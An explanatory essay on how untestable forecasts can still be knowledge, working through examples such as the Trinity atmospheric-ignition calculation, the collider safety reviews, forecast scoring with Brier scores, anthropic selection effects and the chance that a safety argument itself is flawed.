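# When untestable forecasts count as knowledge: cases from science, engineering and existential risk

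## What it means for a forecast to be untestable

An untestable forecast is a claim about the world that nobody can check by watching the event it describes. Some such events would be too destructive to stage, some are too far off, and some involve machines that do not exist yet. Scientists and engineers still make these forecasts, and governments act on them. In *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*, the computer scientist Adam Shimi (2021) compared the problem to curing a disease that has not appeared yet, with no patients to examine and nothing for a new drug to work on. Shimi was writing about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want of them, where researchers in 2021 were working on the danger from a technology that had not been built.

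Shimi calls a way of producing knowledge an epistemic strategy. The main strategy of science is to build a model, derive a prediction and check it against observation. Engineering often uses trial and error: try the best solution available, see how it fails, fix it and try again. Both strategies require the thing being studied, or something very like it, to be available. But Shimi remarked that most fields, including many sciences and engineering disciplines, also use stranger strategies, as does work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future). Astronomers, for example, infer black holes from the light of matter falling into them. Shimi's post defends three arguments about AI by analogy with theoretical computer science.

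One reader objected that engineers don't design modern bridges by tinkering, but use applied mathematics and materials science to get the design right on paper. Shimi replied that this works only once the science exists, and that people built bridges by trial and error for thousands of years before it did. Another reader, who had studied the early universe for a doctorate, thought cosmologists had the same trouble as alignment researchers, and recalled colleagues falling back on personal intuition and rarely trying to settle their differences. This is a useful warning that a field can use an unusual strategy for years without anyone learning whether it works.

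### Why a direct test may be missing

A direct test means observing the very event or system that a claim is about, under the conditions the claim describes. Several different obstacles can rule one out:

- The test would be a catastrophe. Nobody can start a nuclear war to measure how far the smoke would cool the climate.
- Law or ethics forbids it. Under a ban on nuclear explosions, weapons laboratories must vouch for warheads they may not set off.
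- The event is too rare. A reactor design may be so safe that its whole fleet will retire before the accident in question happens once.
- The horizon is too long. A store for nuclear waste may have to hold for 100,000 years.
- The event is past. The asteroid that struck at the end of the Cretaceous will not strike again for the benefit of geologists.
- The system does not exist yet, as with Shimi's future AI.

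The physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972), in *Science and Trans-Science*, used the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One example was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident, estimated at about one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking that figure directly would mean something like running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even then, the expected number of accidents would be one, and the chance of seeing none would be more than one in three.

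Weinberg's other example was the effect of weak radiation on mice. At high doses, 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, roughly what regulators then allowed the public in a year, should raise the rate by half a per cent. Detecting that rise at the 95 per cent confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Raising the dose thirtyfold cuts the number to about 10 million, because the sample needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect. No finite experiment can prove that a dose does no harm at all.

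Some of these obstacles last longer than others. A treaty that forbids a test may lapse, and someone may build the machine a test needs, but no one can repeat the past. A letter replying to Weinberg, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, called for a distinction between questions that scientific institutions can never answer and those they cannot answer yet.

Most claims of these kinds can still be tested indirectly, by checking something else that would come out differently if the claim were false. For the mice, Weinberg mentioned experiments that compare X-rays with more highly ionising radiation. These suggested that at low doses the effect of X-rays grows with the square of the dose. On a purely quadratic curve through the same doubling point, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by 0.0025 per cent, one two-hundredth of the increase on the straight line. Weinberg called the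 experimental evidence only suggestive, since it still rested on extrapolation from high doses. Reactor engineers likewise test valves, bearings and control rods one by one and combine the failure rates in a tree of possible accidents. Even excellent data on the components cannot establish that the tree includes every way a reactor can fail.

### Failing a test and shifting the odds

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957) argued in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* that an indirect test supports a theory only if the theory could have failed it. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars seen close to the Sun would appear slightly displaced from it. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed such stars during the eclipse of 1919 and found the shift. If the shift had clearly been absent, the theory would have been refuted. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which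 could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who pushes a child into the water and a man who dies trying to save one. On Popper's view, a theory that can explain any outcome gains no support from explaining the one that occurs. An outcome confirms a theory only when people without the theory would have expected something else.

A forecast also has to be worded specifically enough that it could turn out to be wrong. Almost nothing could prove a forecast of "serious disruption at some point this century" wrong, so it gives readers very little information.

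Popper also distrusted long-range forecasts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, he held that natural science mostly yields conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". To predict Y unconditionally, a forecaster must also know that X will happen, which is possible over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system meets these conditions, but human society does not, partly because nobody can know in advance what people will discover. By this standard, a claim about what a nuclear war would do to the climate is closer to a scientific prediction than a claim that the war will come.

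Real tests are seldom as decisive as the eclipse story suggests. Nineteenth-century astronomers used Newton's laws to calculate where an unseen planet must be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Popper took this as a critical test that Newton's theory had passed. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had studied with Popper, argued that if Galle had seen nothing, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere, or an asteroid belt hiding the planet, long before they gave up Newton's theory. Indirect tests are especially open to this sort of rescue, since each one needs an extra assumption linking what is tested to what is claimed, and a defender can give up that assumption and keep the claim. Probabilistic forecasts are harder still for Popper's rule, because a one-in-ten chance is compatible with the event happening and with it not happening.

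Bayesians, who treat belief as a matter of degree, ask a different question: how much likelier was this result if the claim is true than if it is false? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in terms of odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false)

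The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a biologist thinks it 20 per cent likely, or odds of 1 to 4, that weak X-rays do far less damage than the straight line implies. An experiment on billions of mice is not feasible, but a comparison with other radiation is. The biologist judges that a certain pattern would appear in that comparison with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. If the pattern appears, the likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. If it does not appear, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.9 and the probability falls to about 5 per cent, which is strong evidence against the claim but does not refute it.

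The size of this increase depends mostly on the 0.1, the probability that the pattern would appear even if the claim were false. If that probability were 60 per cent, the same success would raise the biologist's confidence only from 20 to 25 per cent. Popper's preference for risky predictions therefore has a Bayesian version, which is a preference for results that would be surprising if the claim were false.

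The result also depends on the starting probability. A colleague who began at 1 per cent would accept the same likelihood ratio of 8 and finish at about 7.5 per cent. Bayesians disagree about what makes a starting probability reasonable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. Some allow any consistent set of probabilities, while others also want it to be free of bias. A long run of direct tests would bring the two biologists' probabilities close together wherever they started, but a few indirect tests may not, especially if they all rely on the same extrapolation, because the biologists then can't multiply the likelihood ratios as though the tests were independent.

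### Scoring forecasters

Where events do repeat, another way to judge a forecast is to look at the forecaster's record. Meteorologists have the longest experience of this. Glenn Brier observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that they had been arguing for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale for rating them.

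The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives two sample forecasts, 0.92 for X and 0.34 for Y. If X happens and Y does not, the gaps are 0.08 and 0.34, their squares are 0.0064 and 0.1156, and the score is the average of those squares, 0.061. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25.

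Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. In the example from *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, the answer should turn out to be "yes" for 95 per cent of the questions to which a forecaster gave 95 per cent, and for 7 per cent of those given 7 per cent. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because forecasters of very different skill can pass it. Suppose it rains every other day, and one forecaster says 100 per cent before each wet day and 0 before each dry one, while another says 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25, which is why *Calibeating* recommends the Brier score over calibration alone.

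Neither measure works for a forecast of a single unrepeatable event. Until the event is settled, there is no outcome to score, and if the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to calculate the score. Even once it is settled, one case can't show calibration, which is a frequency, because the only frequencies possible are 0 and 1. The Brier formula does return a score, but it depends mostly on luck. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 10 per cent, and one forecaster says 10 per cent while another says zero. Nine times in ten the disaster does not happen, and the forecaster who said zero gets the better score, 0 against 0.01. Over many such cases, the forecaster who said 10 per cent has the better average, 0.09 against 0.10. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) gives the general principle that the best forecast to submit is the true probability,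 but each case shows only a 1 or a 0, not the probability itself. In this example, the better forecaster's lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 150 cases.

Marginal Revolution's *Allegedly Unique Events* (2019) argues that people who deny that unique events have probabilities are making an excuse for ignoring best estimates. Its counterexample is that nuclear war was more likely during the Cuban Missile Crisis than just after it, when the superpowers had a hotline and a partial test ban. Citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the post adds that the denial can itself be tested. One can score the same people on many questions, each about a unique event, as forecasting tournaments do. A good record is evidence that a forecaster is reliable on such questions, but it cannot establish how reliable they would be on an event unlike any of them.

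### Odds that nobody knows

Forecasts are easier to judge when the odds are known. An insurer pricing fire cover can count thousands of past fires, so the only doubt left is which houses will burn. Economists and philosophers often reserve "risk" for such cases and use "uncertainty" for those where nobody has a sound basis for the odds.

Two forecasts can give the same probability but rest on very different amounts of evidence. For example, someone has drawn 1,000 balls from one urn, and half were red. Nobody has drawn from a second urn, and every mixture of red and black seems equally likely. The chance of red on the next draw is 50 per cent for both. If the next ten balls from each urn are red, the estimate for the first rises only to 50.5 per cent, while the estimate for the second rises to about 92 per cent. The figure "50 per cent" alone doesn't show how little evidence the second estimate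 rested on. Similarly, a forecast of "1 per cent" for a catastrophe doesn't show how much evidence is behind it.

With existential risk, we may not even know which dangers belong on the list. The philosopher of science Adrian Currie (2018), in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, separates this doubt from doubt about how likely a known danger is. Currie also notes that new technologies lack the kind of geological record that asteroids and volcanoes leave, and calls the systems involved "wild", meaning that their parts affect one another and shocks keep arriving from outside. For example, an extreme solar flare would knock out satellites, and the damage would spread through trade, health care and politics in ways that no specialist in one of those fields could follow.

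Such difficulties, and the resources available for meeting them, make up what Currie calls a field's epistemic situation. Scientists adapt to whatever incentives they find, but Currie calls a science "well-adapted" only when those incentives promote the results people want from it, given its epistemic situation. For existential risk, they mostly do not. Funders want goals and likely results stated in advance, and leading journals prefer work from the core of their own discipline. Only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students end up in a permanent university post, so few young researchers can risk an unusual project. All this favours what Currie terms cold searches, which work methodically through ideas close to those already accepted. Researchers who do not yet know where the dangers lie need hot searches, which jump to distant ideas. Currie's models are palaeontology and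 archaeology, whose practitioners also study events they cannot rerun and rely on partial analogies, speculative reconstructions and any evidence they can find.

Currie presents the argument as informal, allows for glaring exceptions, and leaves open which reforms would help. The argument is also a much better guide to which ideas to pursue than to which to believe. A bolder search produces more hypotheses, including false ones, and Currie concedes that with events so improbable, it will sometimes be hard to tell whether the science has got something right.

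## Calculations that an experiment would not destroy the Earth

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, and before two particle colliders opened in 2000 and 2008, physicists had to work out whether an experiment might destroy the Earth. The only direct test was to run the experiment, so they relied on calculation and on evidence that similar events had already happened in nature without harm. Their conclusions have held up, but it is harder to judge how much confidence their arguments justified, because a safety argument can contain errors that the people making it cannot see.

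### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough for fusion, and the fusion then heated the next layer of air, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about this possibility. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later the laboratory's chief theorist, did a calculation. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* quotes a 1991 interview with Horgan in which Bethe recalled that the calculation showed ignition to be "just incredibly unlikely".

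The best-known version of the argument is a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946. That was a year after Trinity, the first bomb test, so the decision to go ahead must have rested on earlier calculations. The report compares the energy that heated air gains and loses, because a nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it.

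To calculate the energy gains, the authors chose the most dangerous reaction they could find. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and break up into a magnesium nucleus and a fast alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The two nuclei can also merge into one and release more energy, but this is rare, and the energy comes out as gamma rays, which cannot keep the reaction going. The other outcomes release less than 17.7 MeV, but the authors assumed that every fusion released the full amount. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the authors also assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse.

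The reaction loses energy through X-rays. The particles from each fusion transfer energy to other nuclei, which transfer some of it to electrons. The hot electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes without heating the next layer.

The safety factor is the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain. As long as it stays above 1, the fire goes out. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that the safety factor shrinks as the temperature rises. Its minimum is only about 1.6, at around 100 billion degrees. The original paper's abstract, reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, calls this decline the one disquieting feature of the result.

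The real safety margin was probably wider than 1.6, because the authors exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. The figure is therefore a bound (a limit that the true value cannot pass if the stated assumptions hold). No bomb could produce the temperature at which it applies. Fast alpha particles travel about 57 metres through air, so they would escape a smaller fireball before sharing their energy. Heating all the nuclei in a ball of air of that radius to 100 billion degrees would take more than a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb, and the authors estimated that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would go into heating the air. The figure also leaves out the energy that electrons in such a large fireball would lose to the light passing through it.

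Even so, the authors acknowledged a remote chance that the fire would spread in some more complicated way. Their argument was complex and had little experimental support, and they called further work "highly desirable".

Bethe had already published a separate argument in March 1946, in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020. He pointed out that the material around an exploding bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, which is at about 20 million degrees. Nuclear reactions should therefore be rarer near the bomb than in a star. Stars serve here as a natural analogue, a natural event or site similar enough to the case of interest to be evidence about it.

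In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse, without telling the experimenters the purpose. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was less likely than the 1946 paper had assumed. This was a good indirect test, because a higher rate would have counted against the argument. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory settled the question by calculating the conditions under which a nuclear detonation would spread. The oceans would need about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and it would also take a 20-million-megaton bomb to set them off. Weaver and Wood concluded that the Earth's actual atmosphere and oceans cannot sustain such a detonation under any circumstances.

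Trinity did not ignite the atmosphere, but this is little evidence that the calculation was right. Even if the chance of ignition had been three in a million, the atmosphere would have survived with a probability of 99.9997 per cent. Survival was almost equally likely whether the calculation was right or wrong, so by Bayes' rule it hardly changes the odds that the calculation was right.

The "three in a million" figure is famous, but its history is doubtful. It comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after talking to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage, according to which Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been above about three in a million, and the result was slightly less. So the number was mainly a limit on what Compton would tolerate.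 Horgan's article gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe replied in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was impossible.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) thought that Compton probably did say it, since Compton seems never to have corrected the article. But Kent found no basis in the 1946 report for deriving a probability. When he asked Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head".

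The participants also differed about how sure they had been. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain at Trinity. In October 1945, Teller wrote to his colleague Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. But Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make it look safe by comparison.

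### Castle Bravo and the age of the Earth

In 1954, Los Alamos physicists did get an important calculation badly wrong. On 1 March they tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15. Fallout spread over some of the islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2008) trace the error to a model that was too narrow. The designers had neglected the reactions of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, but lithium-7 supplied most of the energy.

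The yield was between about two and four times the prediction, an error too large for a safety factor of 1.6 to cover. But the bomb's designers wanted the most accurate figure they could get, so missing a reaction led directly to a wrong answer. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted a limit, so they overstated the reactions they knew about, though this gave no protection against an unknown one. If they had missed something, the comparison with stars would have been stronger evidence of safety than the factor of 1.6.

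A gap in basic theory is harder still to guard against. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which it conducts heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, so rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error. Geologists who judged the Earth's age from its rocks were better placed to suspect a mistake, because their evidence did not depend on Kelvin's theory of heat.

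### Cosmic rays as earlier runs of the experiment

Colliders raised the same worry again, this time about physics that nobody fully understands. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, smashes heavy nuclei together. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, mostly collides protons, at much higher energies. Debate has centred on three possible disasters:

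- Vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough collision might create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- Strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract nuclei and convert them, until the whole Earth was strange matter.
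- Black holes. If space has extra dimensions, a collider might make microscopic black holes. A stable one might slowly swallow the planet.

The main reply is the cosmic ray argument, which Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used in 1983 against the worry that a collider could trigger vacuum decay. Since the Earth and other astronomical bodies formed, fast particles from space have been striking them, often with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions were dangerous, the damage should be visible.

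*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which CERN commissioned, estimates how many collisions of LHC energy cosmic rays have already caused. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 10^17 electronvolts to match an LHC collision when it hits a proton at rest. About 5 × 10^-14 particles with at least that energy arrive per square centimetre per second. The Earth's surface is 5 × 10^18 square centimetres and the planet is 4.5 billion years old, so more than 3 × 10^22 of them have struck it. A total of about 10^17 collisions was expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of some 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area.

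The comparison with cosmic rays has a gap. Collider beams meet head-on, so a heavy new particle may emerge almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, and whatever it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. An electrically neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray might therefore pass through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might stay and grow. If so, the Earth's survival is not evidence that slow black holes are harmless. This gap does not affect the argument about vacuum decay, since a bubble would expand whatever the speed of the collision that started it.

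In 1999, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz made an argument about strangelets that avoids the gap. Cosmic rays sometimes collide with one another in open space. If these collisions produced strangelets, the galaxy's magnetic fields would slow them, and new stars would absorb them and eventually explode. The observed rate of supernovae therefore limits how often collisions can make dangerous strangelets.

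Other evidence came from experiments at lower energies. Joseph Kapusta recounts in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) that dedicated searches at Brookhaven and CERN had found no strangelets. RHIC's data on strange particles later matched a simple thermodynamic model, which Ellis and colleagues used to argue that the LHC would be even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets, if they exist at all.

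### Bounds on the risk

A record of survival can show only that a risk is below some level, and the true risk could be zero. Suppose p is the chance that one LHC programme destroys the body where its collisions take place, and the equivalent of N such programmes has occurred naturally without a disaster. The probability of that record is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). It drops below 5 per cent once pN exceeds 3, so at 95 per cent confidence p is less than 3/N. For the Earth, N is 100,000, which gives a bound of three in 100,000. With a population of 6.5 billion, that is a bound of 195,000 on the expected number of deaths. The Sun's record lowers that bound to about 20 deaths.

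Kent made this point about RHIC. In the laboratory's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000), Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek argued partly from the survival of the Moon, which iron nuclei in cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years. Their bounds on the chance of catastrophe over ten years ran from 2 × 10^-11 to 10^-5, depending on their assumptions about strangelets. The supernova argument gave 2 × 10^-8. Kent multiplied these bounds by a world population of 6 billion and found that the supernova bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths and the weakest lunar bound up to 60,000.

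Kent argues that anyone relying on a bound alone should ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were as high as the bound. Nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but this is standard in risk analysis. The physicists' remarks suggest that they had not thought about the scale of the loss. In the first version of their review, Busza and colleagues said a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their bound of 2 × 10^-8 per decade allows up to one expected catastrophe over that time.

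After Kent's criticisms, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring remarks and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They had always regarded the theoretical case against strangelets as sufficient, and Kent did not dispute that case. The bounds were meant as protection in case the theory was wrong, but they also depend on theory. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent pointed to possible flaws in the assumptions behind the bounds. The lunar bounds also varied by a factor of 500,000 depending on the assumptions chosen.

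To decide how low a bound should be, Kent started from British rules for nuclear waste, which limited the risk of serious harm, typically to a handful of people, to about one in a million per year. Scaling that limit to the world's population, Kent arrived at 10^-15 per year for the destruction of the Earth, or 10^-22 if future generations count equally. Kent conceded that this calculation leaves out the benefits of research, which might one day save many lives.

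### Evidence that only survivors can see

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, raised a different problem. A selection effect distorts the evidence from the Earth's survival, because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Even if something sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves in a region that had escaped, and would look back on a long history without disaster.

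Milan Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, used a toy model to show how observers become overconfident because they cannot find themselves in a past that would have prevented their existence. As an invented example, suppose that a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of striking a planet in some period, and that observers still appear on one in ten of the planets it strikes. Of 1,000 planets where observers would otherwise have appeared, 900 escape and 100 are struck, and observers appear on 10 of those 100. Only 10 of the 910 inhabited planets, or 1.1 per cent, have the catastrophe in their past, so observers who treat their own history as a fair sample will underestimate the danger about ninefold. The error is larger for deadlier catastrophes. Researchers call this hidden region of the past the "anthropic shadow".

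Tegmark and Bostrom addressed this problem by using evidence from objects whose destruction would not have killed us. Every planet from Mercury to Neptune still has its ordinary mass and size after 4.6 billion years, astronomers have watched planets pass in front of other stars, and many stars are over 10 billion years old. This evidence does not cover vacuum decay, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would reach us at the same moment as any sign of it.

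Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often vacuum decay occurs. Let τ be the average time before vacuum decay reaches a given region. The chance that the region survives until time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ were one billion years, a planet that formed two billion years before the Earth would have been about seven times as likely to reach the Earth's present age. Most observers would therefore live on planets that formed early, so the Earth's rather late formation is evidence that τ is longer. Using an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that τ is more than 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence and more than 1.1 billion at 99.9 per cent. The safety review for RHIC had suggested that nature triggers vacuum decay at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do.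 Combining this with their limit on τ, they derived an upper bound of 10^-12 per year on the risk from colliders.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent identified a mistake in the original version. Most catastrophes, such as an asteroid impact or a passing strangelet, can harm a planet only once it exists. If they strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to reach any given age as one that formed early, so the Earth's formation date gives no information about their rate. Vacuum decay is an exception because it would ruin a region whether or not a planet had formed there. In a revised version, Tegmark and Bostrom used the formation date only for vacuum decay.

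Kent's objection to the last step still stands. On conservative assumptions, the RHIC review showed only that nature triggers such events 10 times as often as colliders do. The bound would then be 10^-10 a year, or 0.6 expected deaths a year. Kent also thought it contentious to call even 10^-12 "reassuringly small", given the stakes.

### Several safeguards against black holes

Most of the worry about the LHC concerned black holes. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) granted one pessimistic assumption after another and asked each time whether the Earth would still be safe.

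According to Einstein's theory, gravity between particles is far too weak for the LHC to make a black hole. It could make one only if gravity is much stronger at very short distances, as it might be if space has extra dimensions. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes radiate away their mass, and any made at the LHC should vanish this way in about 10^-27 seconds. No experiment has detected this radiation, but physicists have derived it in several different ways. Quantum theory also gives a more general reason to expect these black holes to decay. A heavy object is stable only if some conserved quantity prevents it from decaying, and a black hole made from a pair of quarks would have no conserved quantity that ordinary matter lacks.

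If that is wrong and the black holes are stable, most would start with an electric charge, because quarks are charged. Cosmic rays would make such black holes too, and the Earth and the Sun would stop the charged ones, yet both have survived for billions of years. So a black hole could be dangerous only if it lost its charge. The known process for this rests on much the same quantum principles as Hawking's radiation, so a flaw in physics that made black holes stable would probably also keep them charged.

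Giddings and Mangano then supposed that the black holes are both stable and neutral, and calculated how fast they would grow. To do serious damage, a black hole must draw in matter from distances much larger than itself, where physicists understand the forces well. For the Earth, they assumed the fastest growth possible. For dense stars, they assumed the slowest. In the simplest versions of the theory, the results depend on the number of dimensions, counting time as one:

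| Dimensions | Minimum time to consume the Earth | Stars that would have died much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Short, even in human terms | White dwarfs, within a few thousand years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarfs, on a similar timescale |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | Heavy white dwarfs, within about 80 million years |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | Neutron stars, within about 10 million years |

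White dwarfs and neutron stars are the dense remains of burnt-out stars. They can stop even a fast, neutral black hole, and astronomers have found some that are more than a billion years old.

To cover more complicated versions of the theory, Giddings and Mangano sorted them by the distance beyond which gravity behaves normally. If this distance is less than about 200 ångströms (20 millionths of a millimetre), a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do any harm. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes should have destroyed white dwarfs long ago. These ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies at any distance. Evidence from distant stars also avoids the selection effect, because people on Earth would have survived to notice if those stars had disappeared.

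This last safeguard is weaker than the overlap suggests. In *The Black Hole Case*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2009) noted that strong magnetic fields around dense stars slow down cosmic rays, so many collisions there have less energy than those at the LHC. The survival of neutron stars therefore could not rule out every scenario. Many white dwarfs have the same problem, and Giddings and Mangano relied on eight that had a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. Eight stars are enough, but only on the further assumption that astronomers have understood them correctly.

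*Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) reports that searches at the LHC have since found no microscopic black holes. A proposed successor would reach about seven times the LHC's design energy, and its safety case is not quite complete. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016) finds that existing data already exclude charged stable black holes at such a machine. A loophole remains for neutral ones, but more data on cosmic rays or stars could close it.

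### The chance that the argument is wrong

Giddings and Mangano did not give a probability of disaster. Many risk assessments do, and Ord and colleagues argue that readers should not take such figures at face value. When a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's reasoning is sound. It leaves out argument failure, the possibility that the theory, model or calculation is wrong.

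Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so the probability of X is the probability of "X and A" plus the probability of "X and not A". By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of "X and A" is P(X|A) × P(A), where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. The other term splits in the same way, which gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

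In the example that Ord and colleagues give, a report puts P(X|A) at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw. Even if it does, the catastrophe is still unlikely, and the reader puts P(X|not A) at one in 1,000 as well. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change if the reported risk had been zero.

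Extra uncertainty is more likely to raise than lower a risk estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher. It hardly matters for moderate risks, where it might change an estimate from 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent.

The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate from a statistical model that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best journals do. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get between 1 and 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. These rates are only a rough guide to errors in physics, and many errors don't change a paper's conclusion. But long arguments have many places to go wrong. The supernova argument about strangelets, which produced a bound of two in a billion per year, has around 30 steps. An error rate of only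 one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake.

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues split it into three parts:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Kelvin's theory was missing a source of heat. At Castle Bravo the theory was adequate, but the model left out a reaction. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Separating errors of theory, model and calculation is useful because different checks catch different mistakes. Repeating the sums will catch a slip in arithmetic, but it would not have revealed the heat source missing from Kelvin's theory.

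A second argument for the same conclusion can help with all three if it is independent. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. In the example above, the second term would drop from one in a million to one in a billion. But real arguments usually share some assumptions. If the second argument fails one time in ten when the first has failed, the second term shrinks only tenfold.

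Giddings and Mangano did well by this standard, and Ord and colleagues praised them for it. Their astrophysical argument mattered only if the arguments from decay and from charge had both failed. But Ord and colleagues did not think the LHC's safety report should settle the question. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of a flaw in the safety argument multiplied by the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if the probability of a flaw were as low as one in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent, and they saw no argument for a figure that low.

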